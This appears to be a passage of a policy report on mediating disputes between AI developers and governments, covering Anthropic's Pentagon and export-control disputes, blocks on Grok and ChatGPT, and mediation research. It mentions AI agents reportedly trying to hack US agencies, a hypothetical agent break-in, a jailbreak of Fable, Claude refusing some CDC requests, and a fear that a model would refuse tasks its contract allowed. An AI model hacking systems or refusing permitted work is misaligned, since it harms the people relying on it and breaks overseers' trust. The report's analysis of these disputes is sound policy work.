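The settlement was quick but gave other developers little guidance. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions. But in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, he criticises "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic asked for a transparent process, set out in law, that would apply equally to all leading developers.

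### The Pentagon and the limits on Claude

The dispute over military use began as a contract negotiation. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude or technically block a forbidden use.

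Much of this is known because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its records. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes private emails from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 in which Amodei and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, exchanged draft contract terms. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

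The two sides were also arguing in public. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. News reports used unnamed sources to describe both sides' positions. In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise".

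On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The judge later counted it against the government that these threats were contradictory, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

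Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3.47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He called the decision "final".

But Michael kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received the formal designation letter, dated 3 March. The email suggests the remaining disagreement over wording may have been small, though he could have been too optimistic, and the two sides signed nothing.

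Several of the department's complaints depended on facts that a third party could have checked. Michael wrote in his memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic had claimed an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call for permission for an exception to one of the two limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had already confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

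The memorandum's most serious claim was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The department backed away from this claim in court. By then, nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, or that the department and cloud companies test each new model before approving it. A technical expert acceptable to both sides could have checked the claim in February.

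Better information might not have helped. The judge concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. If she was right, the facts about Claude's design would not have changed the government's mind. A mediator could still have proposed that both sides stop talking to the press, since the memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. But Anthropic would then have had to stay silent on a matter of public interest to keep its largest government customer, and the judge held that punishing it for speaking violated the First Amendment.

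### What the courts decided

Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two laws. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that a federal court in California temporarily blocked the designation under the first law on 26 March, and that the challenge to the designation under the second law went to the appeals court in Washington, DC. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" in the meantime.

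The two sides stayed in contact during the lawsuits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Amodei was due to meet the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on 17 April, after Anthropic announced Mythos and the administration saw what it could do. Anthropic told the court in California that its talks with White House officials that day were constructive. The government was discussing cooperation on one Claude model while defending its decision to blacklist the company as a security risk.

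On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the first law allowed.

Four weeks later the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not dispute the California court's conclusions, but held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks the contract allowed. That fear is compatible with the finding that Anthropic cannot alter a model already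 in use, because the company could still put restrictions into the next one.

Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

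The judgments concern the government's power to penalise or exclude Anthropic. They do not give the two sides a contract or decide which limits a developer should be able to put on military use. The judge in California accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, and the department had begun removing Claude months earlier. During the private talks, Amodei had offered to help the department switch suppliers. Separating on those terms would have spared both sides the litigation, but the government wanted either unrestricted use of Claude or a much wider ban.

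### Blocks on Grok and ChatGPT

Governments outside the United States have usually blocked the product in dispute. Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia restricted it the next day. Users of X, Musk's social network, had been using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including women and children. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, on condition that X keep the promises it had made in a letter to the government.

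Because the images were public, neither government needed the developer's records, and officials could test for themselves whether Grok still produced such images. This made the dispute simpler to settle than one over a break-in.

In an early dispute, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that the company had shown no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and met by video with the Garante, which then published a list of conditions. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

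The April 2023 agreement restored the service but did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal. A mediated agreement could leave the same question open unless it stated which claims it resolved and whether the regulator could still impose a penalty.

### When direct talks were enough

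| Dispute | First move | What each side held | Talks and third parties | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The US government demanded withdrawal after Amazon's warning | Government: export controls and penalties. Anthropic: technical skills and a possible lawsuit | Private talks and public statements; no known mediator; CAISI tested the safeguards | 18 days | Government lifted the controls in return for security commitments |
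| Military use of Claude, 2025–26 | The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" | Government: contracts and blacklisting. Anthropic: technology the military wanted, and lawsuits | Private emails and public argument; no known mediator; judges examined the facts | 12 weeks of emails before the blacklisting, then almost nine months to 20 November | No contract; one ruling for each side; request for rehearing pending |
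| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Both governments blocked access | Governments: access to users. X and xAI: control of the product | Direct contact and public announcements; no known mediator | 12 days in Malaysia, 22 in Indonesia | Access restored after new safeguards and promises |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The Garante restricted data processing | Garante: orders and fines. OpenAI: control of the product | Direct talks on public conditions; no known mediator | Four weeks to restore the service | Access restored; €15 million fine in 2024 |

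The two American disputes are useful to compare because they overlapped in time and involved the same company and administration. The Trump administration and Anthropic were already fighting each other in court when they settled the Fable dispute, so hostility alone does not explain why the Pentagon talks failed.

A better explanation is what each side had to give up. In the Fable case, Anthropic could fix the jailbreak without admitting it had been dangerous, and the government could lift the controls without admitting they had been unnecessary. The Pentagon, by contrast, demanded that Anthropic abandon two limits the company regarded as part of its purpose. Hegseth had said publicly that the department must have unrestricted use for every lawful purpose. After he and the president denounced the company, any compromise would have looked like a retreat.

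The disputes over Grok and ChatGPT resemble the Fable case. In all three, the government cut off a product, the developer changed it, and the government allowed it back. The government could offer to restore access while giving up almost nothing, and the developer lost users every day until it agreed. A mediator would have had little to add once both sides knew which changes were needed.

A quick settlement may still be unfair. Anthropic accepted lasting commitments over a jailbreak it considered harmless, under an order that at least one legal expert doubted would survive in court. Another developer that could not afford to stay offline while a judge considered the case might have accepted a worse demand. The developer is the weaker side in such disputes and may benefit more from a third party than the government does.

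The Pentagon case reached the courts partly because Anthropic could afford to litigate, had already suffered much of the damage it feared, and had received a formal designation that a court could review. A small developer might not have had the money, and one whose government had merely stopped responding might have had no decision to challenge. Four disputes, all involving wealthy companies, are too small and skewed a sample to estimate how often either situation occurs.

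### Settlements that nobody sees

The table includes only disputes that became public. Governments and developers settle others privately, and a few of these have become public by accident. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the episode only because government lawyers raised it in the Pentagon case.

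In a second example, which a source described to Herrera and Nolan, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos some weeks before the Fable dispute, and Anthropic quickly did. The public heard about the request because the Fable dispute made reporters curious about it. Other accounts suggested that the company was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A private understanding between a developer and its home state can thus harm a foreign company that had no part in the talks.

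The third example became public while it was happening. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, and the company complied and delayed the full release. Sobhan quotes Sam Altman saying this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". If Altman and the government had kept quiet, outsiders might have taken the delay for an ordinary business decision.

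Disputes over break-ins are especially likely to stay hidden. The Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which AI agents reportedly tried to hack, have good reasons not to discuss weaknesses in their systems, and a developer would also want to avoid publicity. The Department of Commerce also restricted Fable 5, so after such an incident it could ask for concessions as a regulator, and the public might never learn that the concessions were connected to the incident.

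The missing cases make it impossible to calculate how often direct talks succeed. Court cases always leave a record, but problems solved by telephone usually don't, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often talks fail. Some failed talks also go unrecorded, for instance when a small developer drops a product or a government stops asking for an explanation. Any mediators who worked in secret would be missing too.

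## What makes mediation succeed or fail?

As far as public accounts show, no mediator took part in the known disputes between AI developers and governments, so there are no results to study. Most research on mediation concerns wars and international crises, where there are hundreds of cases. Some of the findings apply to AI incidents, but others depend on features of war that AI incidents lack.

### How much mediation helps

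*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) cites two studies suggesting that mediation helps. William Dixon looked at 640 disputes between states since the Second World War and found that mediation and communication were associated with less escalation and more peaceful settlements. Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels in civil wars were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully when they had a mediator.

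*Mediating International Crises* combines experiments on human subjects with historical data from the International Crisis Behavior project, which covers crises from 1918 onwards. In the historical data, mediated crises were more likely to end in agreement and more often involved compromise. In the experiments, mediation also shortened the crises and left the parties more satisfied with the outcome, though the participants had far less at stake than a government at war.

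Historical comparisons can mislead because the parties choose whether to have a mediator. If they accept one mainly when they are already close to agreement, the mediator will get credit for a peace they would have reached anyway. *Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley 2006) gives the example of Camp David, where President Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel in 1978. By then the two countries had fought five wars, and the Egyptian president had already taken the political risk of visiting Jerusalem. Comparisons can also make mediators look less effective than they are. Most attempts to mediate in the Congo's war of 1998 to 2002 failed, but with seven states and several rebel groups fighting, any mediator would have struggled.

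Beardsley used statistical models that account for how the parties came to have a mediator. He found that mediation tends to occur where success is already likely, or where a party has a devious reason for it, such as stalling. Even after allowing for this, mediation helped. It worked best when well-resourced mediators used every tactic they had and neither side was stalling.

The first AI disputes to go to mediation will probably be ones that were already close to settlement, so a few early successes would prove little. Researchers who study divorce can avoid this problem by using random assignment. *Divorce Mediation* (Emery, Sbarra and Grover, 2005) reports on a project that assigned families to mediation at random and followed them for twelve years. Nobody can assign mediators to wars at random, and there are too few disputes between AI developers and governments to try it with them.

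### When the parties are ready to settle

William Zartman (2001) argues in *The Timing of Peace Initiatives* that parties resolve a conflict only when they are ready to, usually when they can no longer get what they want by acting alone. He calls this a ripe moment. It requires a mutually hurting stalemate, which he defines, in an essay that Burgess and Burgess quote, as a situation in which neither side can win and continuing hurts both. The parties must also see a way out, meaning they sense that a negotiated solution is possible even if they don't yet know what it would look like.

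*Negotiation and Conflict Management* (Zartman, 2007) explains ripeness with two standard games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by fighting on, whatever the other does. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each would rather swerve than crash. A conflict becomes ripe when the parties stop seeing it as a prisoner's dilemma and start seeing it as chicken. Before then, what they have already put into the conflict tends to push them further into deadlock.

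Diplomats think in similar terms. The National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) quotes Henry Kissinger as saying that "stalemate is the most propitious condition for settlement". But ripeness is difficult to test, because an observer can call the moment ripe if talks succeed and unripe if they fail. The idea is useful only if a mediator can recognise the moment in advance. *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook by Zartman and de Soto, therefore advises mediators to check whether a stalemate exists, find out how the parties see their own position, and encourage a ripe moment if there isn't one.

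The Fable talks fit this account fairly well. The shutdown was costing Anthropic sales, the government faced a possible lawsuit, and a joint framework for judging jailbreaks offered both sides a way out. The Pentagon had less reason to settle its own dispute with Anthropic because it could buy AI from other companies.

Zartman also links ripe moments to a catastrophe that is approaching, has happened or has only just been avoided. A serious near miss with an AI system might therefore make governments and developers more willing to agree on how to handle the next one, even if they have little left to settle about the first.

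### How hard a mediator should push

Researchers usually distinguish three styles of mediation. A facilitator hosts the talks or carries messages, much as in good offices. A formulator also proposes terms, and a manipulator uses rewards or threats as leverage. Jacob Bercovitch pioneered a contingency approach, in which the best style depends on the dispute, the parties and the mediator. *Using the Right Tool for the Job* (Beardsley, 2013) builds on this work.

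Manipulation gets more agreements, but they may not last. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared the three styles in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did the most to make a formal agreement more likely and to ease the crisis. Facilitation did the most to reduce tension lastingly.

In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) offers an explanation and tests it on crises from the same period. A mediator helps the parties find terms that both can accept in the short run, but may do so by adding incentives that would not otherwise exist. When the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement can prove less durable than one they would have reached on their own.

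Rwanda is Beardsley's most serious example. Outside powers pressed the government and the rebels to sign the Arusha Accords in 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force to protect the deal. The force arrived late and was weak, and Hutu extremists whom the negotiators had excluded from the peace process used the opening to prepare for genocide. *Muscular mediation and ripeness theory* lists conditions for such a disaster, including that one party could attack the other side's civilians and that the mediator has not sent enough troops to prevent it.

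Two other cases show when leverage is worth its risks. In Bosnia, mediators without much leverage failed for years, until Richard Holbrooke's pressure, backed by NATO bombing, stopped the killing. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, could not reward or punish either side when he mediated between Indonesia and the rebels of Aceh. But the 2004 tsunami and the Indonesian army's gains had already made both sides more willing to talk. Beardsley concludes that mediators should save heavy pressure for stopping mass killing and otherwise let the parties reach a settlement they will want to keep.

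By this rule, most AI incidents call for light mediation. The danger Beardsley describes could still arise if a mediator got a developer to sign by promising something that a later government withdrew. The Fable settlement carries less of this risk, since the US government can still reimpose its restrictions. Agreements about AI models also go out of date quickly, so a promise to monitor one model does little a year later unless it covers that model's successors.

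The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) recommends precise agreements that include realistic timetables, monitoring and a procedure for settling later disagreements. The HD Centre's *It ain't over 'til it's over* notes that many critics fault mediators for getting a deal and leaving others to carry it out. For an AI incident, the follow-up could be as modest as the mediator calling both sides back after three months to check whether the developer had met its deadlines for giving notice.

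Mediators can also help leaders make concessions they would find hard to defend at home. In *Pain, pressure and political cover*, Beardsley (2010) argues that a leader who accepts a mediator's proposal can present compromise as prudent or spread the blame for a disappointing result. The US defence secretary had publicly demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and such cover might have helped him settle for less. But it works only if the public learns of the mediation, so parties who want it would have to disclose the mediator's role once the talks ended.

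### Why the parties may not believe a neutral mediator

Saadia Touval and Zartman argued that mediators usually have interests of their own and succeed through leverage, whether or not they are impartial. By contrast, Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, wrote that "the honest broker must, above all, be neutral".

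Kydd went further and argued that bias is necessary for one task, persuading one side to make a concession because the other will otherwise fight. In his model, side 1 is content with the present division of whatever is in dispute and must decide how much to offer side 2, which may be willing to fight for more. The mediator has some information about whether side 2 is willing to fight, but that information could be wrong.

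Side 1 offers more if it believes side 2 will fight than if it believes side 2 will back down, and a larger offer makes conflict less likely. A mediator who wants only to prevent conflict therefore has a reason to warn that side 2 will fight, even when it would back down. Side 1 understands this, so it learns nothing from the warning.

In the model, a settlement is worth *b* times *x* to the mediator, where *x* is side 1's share and *b* is the mediator's bias towards side 1. Conflict also leaves the mediator worse off. If *b* is zero, all settlements are worth the same to the mediator, who will say whatever makes a settlement most likely. If *b* is positive, the mediator dislikes needless concessions by side 1 and has a reason to speak up when side 2 is bluffing. But *b* must not be too large, because a mediator who cared more about side 1's share than side 1 did would advise against concessions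 that side 1 would want to make.

Kydd uses this to explain why Haig failed. Haig sent word to Argentina's military ruler that Britain would fight, which was true. The ruler did not believe it, and Haig, who sympathized with Britain, would have had reason to send the same message if it had been false. In 1999, by contrast, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin held talks in Belgrade with the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević. The Russians warned Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's proposals. According to Kydd, Serbia could believe the Russians because they were on its side. He acknowledges a rival account, in which Russia no longer sided with Milošević and the threat of invasion was unimportant.

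The statistical support for Kydd's theory is indirect. Kydd cites Patrick Regan's finding that neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones. In Christopher Gelpi's data on crises between 1918 and 1988, a state that challenged another did worse if it was allied to the mediator, as the theory predicts. But many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers, and Kydd concedes that they may have swayed their allies with rewards and threats.

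The United Nations, by contrast, calls impartiality a cornerstone of mediation, meaning that a mediator treats everyone fairly and has no material interest in the result. This is different from neutrality, since UN mediators must uphold certain principles. The two positions partly concern different problems. A biased mediator may be more believable to one side, but the other side must also agree to have that mediator. Kydd's argument also covers only advice about whether the other side will fight, so it gives no reason to prefer a biased mediator who only hosts the talks.

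In the Fable dispute, CAISI was roughly like Kydd's believable adviser, since it was part of the government and judged Anthropic's safeguards favourably. A developer would likewise want to hear that a government's threat was real from someone close to its own side.

Kydd also explains why good mediators are rare. The ideal mediator is close to the side receiving the advice and knows a lot about the other side, but people who know a side well often come to share its views. For example, an engineer who has spent ten years at AI companies could read a developer's logs, but a ministry might suspect the engineer of sympathizing with former colleagues.

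Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, asked when a mediator can help two parties trust each other, assuming that mediators have no built-in commitment to honesty. A mediator who only wants the sides to cooperate has a reason to vouch for both, whether or not they are trustworthy. Trust matters after an AI incident because a ministry needs to know whether the developer is telling the truth about its records and will keep its promises.

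### An example in numbers

An invented case shows how much a mediator's information can matter. An AI agent has broken into a ministry's server, and only the developer knows whether the incident was minor or serious. The ministry considers each equally likely. An open fight, through courts and the press, would cost the state $3 million and the developer $4 million. In that fight, the state could expect to win $4 million from the developer if the incident was minor, or $16 million if it was serious.

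If the incident was minor, a fight would leave the state with 1 (4 minus 3) and cost the developer 8 (4 plus 4). If it was serious, a fight would leave the state with 13 and cost the developer 20. The state makes one demand, and the developer pays it if a fight would cost at least as much as the demand.

| The state's approach | State receives if minor | State receives if serious | State's average | Chance of a fight |
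|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | None |
| Demand 20 | 1, after a fight | 20 | 10.5 | Half |
| Verify, then demand 8 or 20 | 8 | 20 | 14 | None |

Without verification, the state does best on average by demanding 20. This leads to a fight half the time, and each fight wastes 7 in total. The average waste is therefore 3.5, which is the difference between 10.5 and 14.

Suppose a mediator now asks the developer in confidence how bad the incident was. A developer with a serious incident would save 12 by calling it minor if the state believed the mediator's report, so the mediator will hear "minor" either way. Kydd makes the same point about bluffing in general, arguing that a party with a reason to mislead its opponent has the same reason to mislead a mediator whom the opponent trusts. The state learns nothing and continues to demand 20, and a fight still follows half the time. Even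 if the mediator discovered the truth, the state might suspect that a mediator who wanted only to avoid a fight would always recommend a demand of 8.

Economists have studied mediators who follow a fixed rule designed to make the parties honest. In this example, the mediator would have to send some developers who claim a minor incident into a fight, since otherwise every developer would make that claim. If the mediator sends a fraction *f* of them, it can charge a developer that admits a serious incident at most 8 + 12*f*. The state then gets 8 + 2.5*f* on average, which is never more than the 10.5 it can get without a mediator. Kydd also doubts that a real mediator would follow such a rule, because the mediator would have to let some talks fail even when it knows they could succeed.

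Imperfect information can help if it is accurate enough. The state will lower its demand to 8 only if it thinks the chance of a serious incident is below 7/19, or about 37 per cent. If an independent expert who is right 60 per cent of the time reported a minor incident, the state's estimate would fall from 50 to 40 per cent, and it would still demand 20. If the expert were right 70 per cent of the time, the state would follow the report. It would get 11.15 on average, and the chance of a fight would fall from 50 to 15 per cent.

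Verification in this example benefits only the state. A developer with a minor incident loses 8 whether it fights or opens its logs and pays, so it has no reason to open them. But a mediator could propose that the state demand only 6 from a developer whose logs show a minor incident. That developer would save 2, and the state would still average 13. A developer that refused to open its logs would appear to be hiding a serious incident. A mediator who knows nothing about the incident can still help by arranging for someone else to check it.

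### Six conditions for mediating an AI incident

The research and the example suggest six conditions for successful mediation. How well an AI dispute meets them depends greatly on whether it began with an agent's break-in or a government's restriction on a model.

| Condition | What it requires | After a break-in | After a restriction or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Everyone who could wreck a deal agrees to talk | Likely from the two sides, doubtful from the home state | Likely |
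| Costly stalemate | Both sides lose by waiting and know it | Usually missing | Often present |
| Leverage | Someone can reward agreement or make refusal costly | Depends on the affected state's importance to the developer | Strong on the government's side |
| Credible information | Each side can believe what it hears about the facts | Missing at first but obtainable | Better, since both can test the product |
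| Authority to commit | Negotiators can deliver what they promise | Strong for the developer, partial for the state | Mostly present |
| Fallback | Something worse follows if talks fail | Often weak | Usually strong |

Disputes over blocked products meet most of the conditions for successful mediation, so the parties often settle them without help. Break-ins leave more for a mediator to do but meet fewer of the conditions.

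A developer that wants to keep its customers and a ministry that wants information both have reasons to talk, but the developer's home state may refuse to join them. The United Nations advises mediators to work out whose consent is necessary, start with the willing parties if their consent is enough, and gradually bring in others. If the home state has forbidden the developer to share the disputed logs, the talks could begin with repairs and early warning.

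Parties that consent to mediation may still act in bad faith. A developer could use confidential talks to delay bad news until after a product launch, and a ministry could use them to hide its own poor security. The United Nations says mediators should be able to suspend their work or withdraw if they think the parties are negotiating in bad faith. A short deadline would also limit the damage from stalling.

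A break-in rarely produces a hurting stalemate. The agent has left the server, the ministry can repair the flaw, and the developer can keep selling its products during the dispute. Publicity may hurt both sides, but less reliably than the losses from a shutdown.

A government that cannot threaten a developer's sales will need to get leverage from someone else. The United Nations notes that mediators can sometimes use incentives or penalties that outsiders offer. Several small states could tell a developer that they would all judge it by its conduct in one case before buying from it. A mediator could relay this to the developer without making a threat.

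The records that could settle the facts usually exist, and outside experts could compare the developer's logs with the ministry's if both sides gave them access.

A chief executive can order engineers to change a product or send a warning, but a minister can't promise how a court will rule or bind a future parliament, and in many countries the police decide for themselves whom to investigate. A negotiator's superior may also act before the talks are finished. In the Pentagon talks, an under secretary was still sending Anthropic draft terms after his superior had announced the blacklisting. A mediator should find out at the start who must approve an agreement and whether that person is willing to wait for one.

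Finally, the fallback determines how seriously the developer takes the talks. If the law in the numerical example gave the state no prospect of payment, the state would only lose 3 by fighting, and the developer could safely refuse every demand. Australia was in a similar position over the Medicare breach because OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty, though public anger gave the company a different reason to respond. Fines or lawsuits should be left to a regulator or court, because the United Nations tells mediators to avoid association with punitive measures.

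### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Parties to a war are often unsure how long the other side is willing to fight, and nobody can learn that from a document. After an AI incident, the parties are more often unsure about what happened, which investigators may be able to establish. Kydd's problem of a mediator whom nobody believes is therefore easier to solve here than in the cases he studied.

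The parties are also less equal in law than two warring states. A government has no legal authority over an enemy state, but it can pass laws that apply to a developer operating in its territory, so it may prefer to regulate. The developer, unlike a neighbouring state, can stop doing business in the country. Either choice would end the talks without an agreement.

Many wars last for years, so mediators can wait for a better moment. An AI incident, however, can require a decision within hours, such as whether to shut down a model whose agents are still active. At that point the developer should act and inform those affected. A mediator could begin later, when the remaining questions are about responsibility and future conduct.

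Research on whether agreements last also assumes that the parties mostly control whether they comply. A government can order its troops to observe a ceasefire, but a developer that sincerely promises to keep its agents out of government systems may still fail to control its next model. An agreement for AI incidents would therefore need to set different consequences for a broken promise and for a technical failure that the developer reported promptly.

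## Could an existing mediation body take an AI case?

A ministry and a developer can appoint any mediator they both trust. But they would also have to agree, in the middle of a dispute, on the procedure, the costs and what stays confidential. An existing body has rules for most of this and staff who can help find a mediator. There are four main candidates:

- National Contact Points, government offices that hear complaints about multinational companies;
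- the International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in 2025;
- the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, together with a UN treaty that helps to enforce mediated settlements;
- the High Commissioner on National Minorities, who practises quiet diplomacy for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

### Complaints to a National Contact Point

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its guidelines for multinational companies in 1976. The guidelines are governments' recommendations on subjects such as human rights, disclosure, consumer interests and technology. Each of the 52 countries that adhere to them must have a National Contact Point, which promotes the guidelines and handles complaints that a company has not followed them. Australia and the United States both have one.

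The OECD's *FAQ on the NCP Grievance Mechanism* describes the procedure, which is free and has up to five stages. If a complaint involves several countries, their contact points have about two months to decide which will lead. The lead office then has about three months to assess whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers about six months of help in reaching an agreement, usually through mediation. It then has about three months to publish a final statement, and may later check whether the company has kept its promises. The process should take 12 to 14 months in total.

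In practice, cases take far longer. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), those concluded in 2025 had lasted 883 days on average, or almost two and a half years, which was about six months less than the year before. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape* found that 41 per cent of the contact points had no more than one full-time post in 2024.

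Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record. They closed 56 cases that year, 30 of which they had accepted for examination. About 12 of the 30 went to mediation, and about three of those ended in agreement. The OECD counts seven agreements in all, so some parties presumably settled in another way.

The share of mediated cases that ended in agreement fell from 73 per cent in 2023 (eight of 11) to 57 per cent in 2024 (four of seven) and 25 per cent in 2025 (three of 12). With so few cases each year, the fall may not indicate a real decline. Over the three years, half of the mediated cases ended in agreement.

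The mediation is only partly confidential. The OECD lists cases in a public database, although contact points can choose when to report them. What the parties say in mediation stays confidential, and the contact point publishes the terms of an agreement only if the parties consent.

### When the company refuses

Companies do not have to take part, according to OECD Watch (2024), a network that helps people file complaints. A contact point also cannot order a remedy. In 2025, 39 per cent of the cases that ended without agreement did so because the company refused to mediate, down from 59 per cent in 2024.

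But a company cannot end the case by refusing. Contact points can still publish recommendations, and did so in 96 per cent of their final statements on cases without agreement in 2025. Some also decide whether the company observed the guidelines. They did this in seven cases that year and found against the company every time.

In April 2021, an alliance of app-based transport workers complained to the Dutch contact point about Uber drivers' earnings and the way the company blocked their accounts. The two sides could not agree on terms of reference for mediation. In May 2025 the contact point found that Uber had failed to observe the guidelines in three ways. One concerned the blocking of accounts, and here the contact point pointed to the risks of decisions made by algorithm.

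A public finding of this kind is a mild fallback, because no penalty follows. Contact points also do much less follow-up than they plan. They planned to follow up on 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but reported on only six cases in 2025. Companies had carried out all the recommendations in two of these and none in another two. The contact points drew no conclusion about the last two.

Sometimes a finding brings the sides back to talks much later. In January 2022 the British contact point found that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had broken the guidelines when it readmitted a Thai company accused of abuses in Cambodia. Three years later Bonsucro and the complainants resumed talks on their own and reached an agreement.

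### Complaints about AI, and complaints by governments

The OECD counts AI and social media companies in the information and communication sector. This sector drew 13 complaints in 2025, nearly double its historical average, but it is unclear from the total how many concerned AI. Of the cases the OECD describes in its report, Uber's is the closest to an AI dispute, and none involves a developer of advanced models.

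Such complaints have become easier to write since February 2026, when the OECD published guidance on how companies that develop or use AI should apply its standards. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) describes the guidance as an aid to carrying out both the OECD's guidelines for multinationals and its separate AI principles. The Australian contact point (AusNCP) promotes it in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). A complainant could cite the guidance as the standard of care that a developer should have met.

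It is less clear whether a state could file the complaint. The OECD allows a complaint from "any individual or organisation with a legitimate interest", which does not obviously exclude a ministry. But its statistics divide complainants into individuals, non-governmental organisations and trade unions, with no category for governments.

The nearest precedent is a complaint that two French members of parliament made in June 2023 about Shein, a Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer. Shein took part in mediation, but the sides did not reach an agreement. In September 2025 the French contact point found that the company had not observed several of the guidelines. Shein disputed the finding. The complaint came from legislators rather than the French government, but it concerned a company from a country that does not adhere to the guidelines. A contact point could similarly hear a complaint about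 a Chinese AI developer that operates in its country.

### The International Organization for Mediation

The International Organization for Mediation (IOMed) is much newer. States signed its convention in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025, according to Conflict of Laws' *The Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed)*, and IOMed opened there that October. China led its creation, and the chair of its governing council linked it to China's Global Governance Initiative at the opening, as IOMed's *The Inauguration of the International Organization for Mediation Headquartered in Hong Kong* (2025) records.

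IOMed's *Scope of Cases* lists three classes of dispute:

- disputes between states, which can concern law, facts or "any issues of concern between them";
- commercial or investment disputes between a state and a person or company from another state;
- international commercial disputes between private parties.

The parties must consent, either before or after the dispute arises. States that have not joined may also use IOMed, on conditions set by its governing council. The parties share the costs equally unless they agree otherwise.

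IOMed's member states and council nominate the mediators, who must be competent in a field such as law, commerce, industry or finance. None of them has to understand computer security, but the secretary-general, Teresa Cheng, points out in The Standard's *IOMed achieves growth in membership and successful mediation cases* that parties can choose mediators with specialist knowledge of fields such as shipping or construction.

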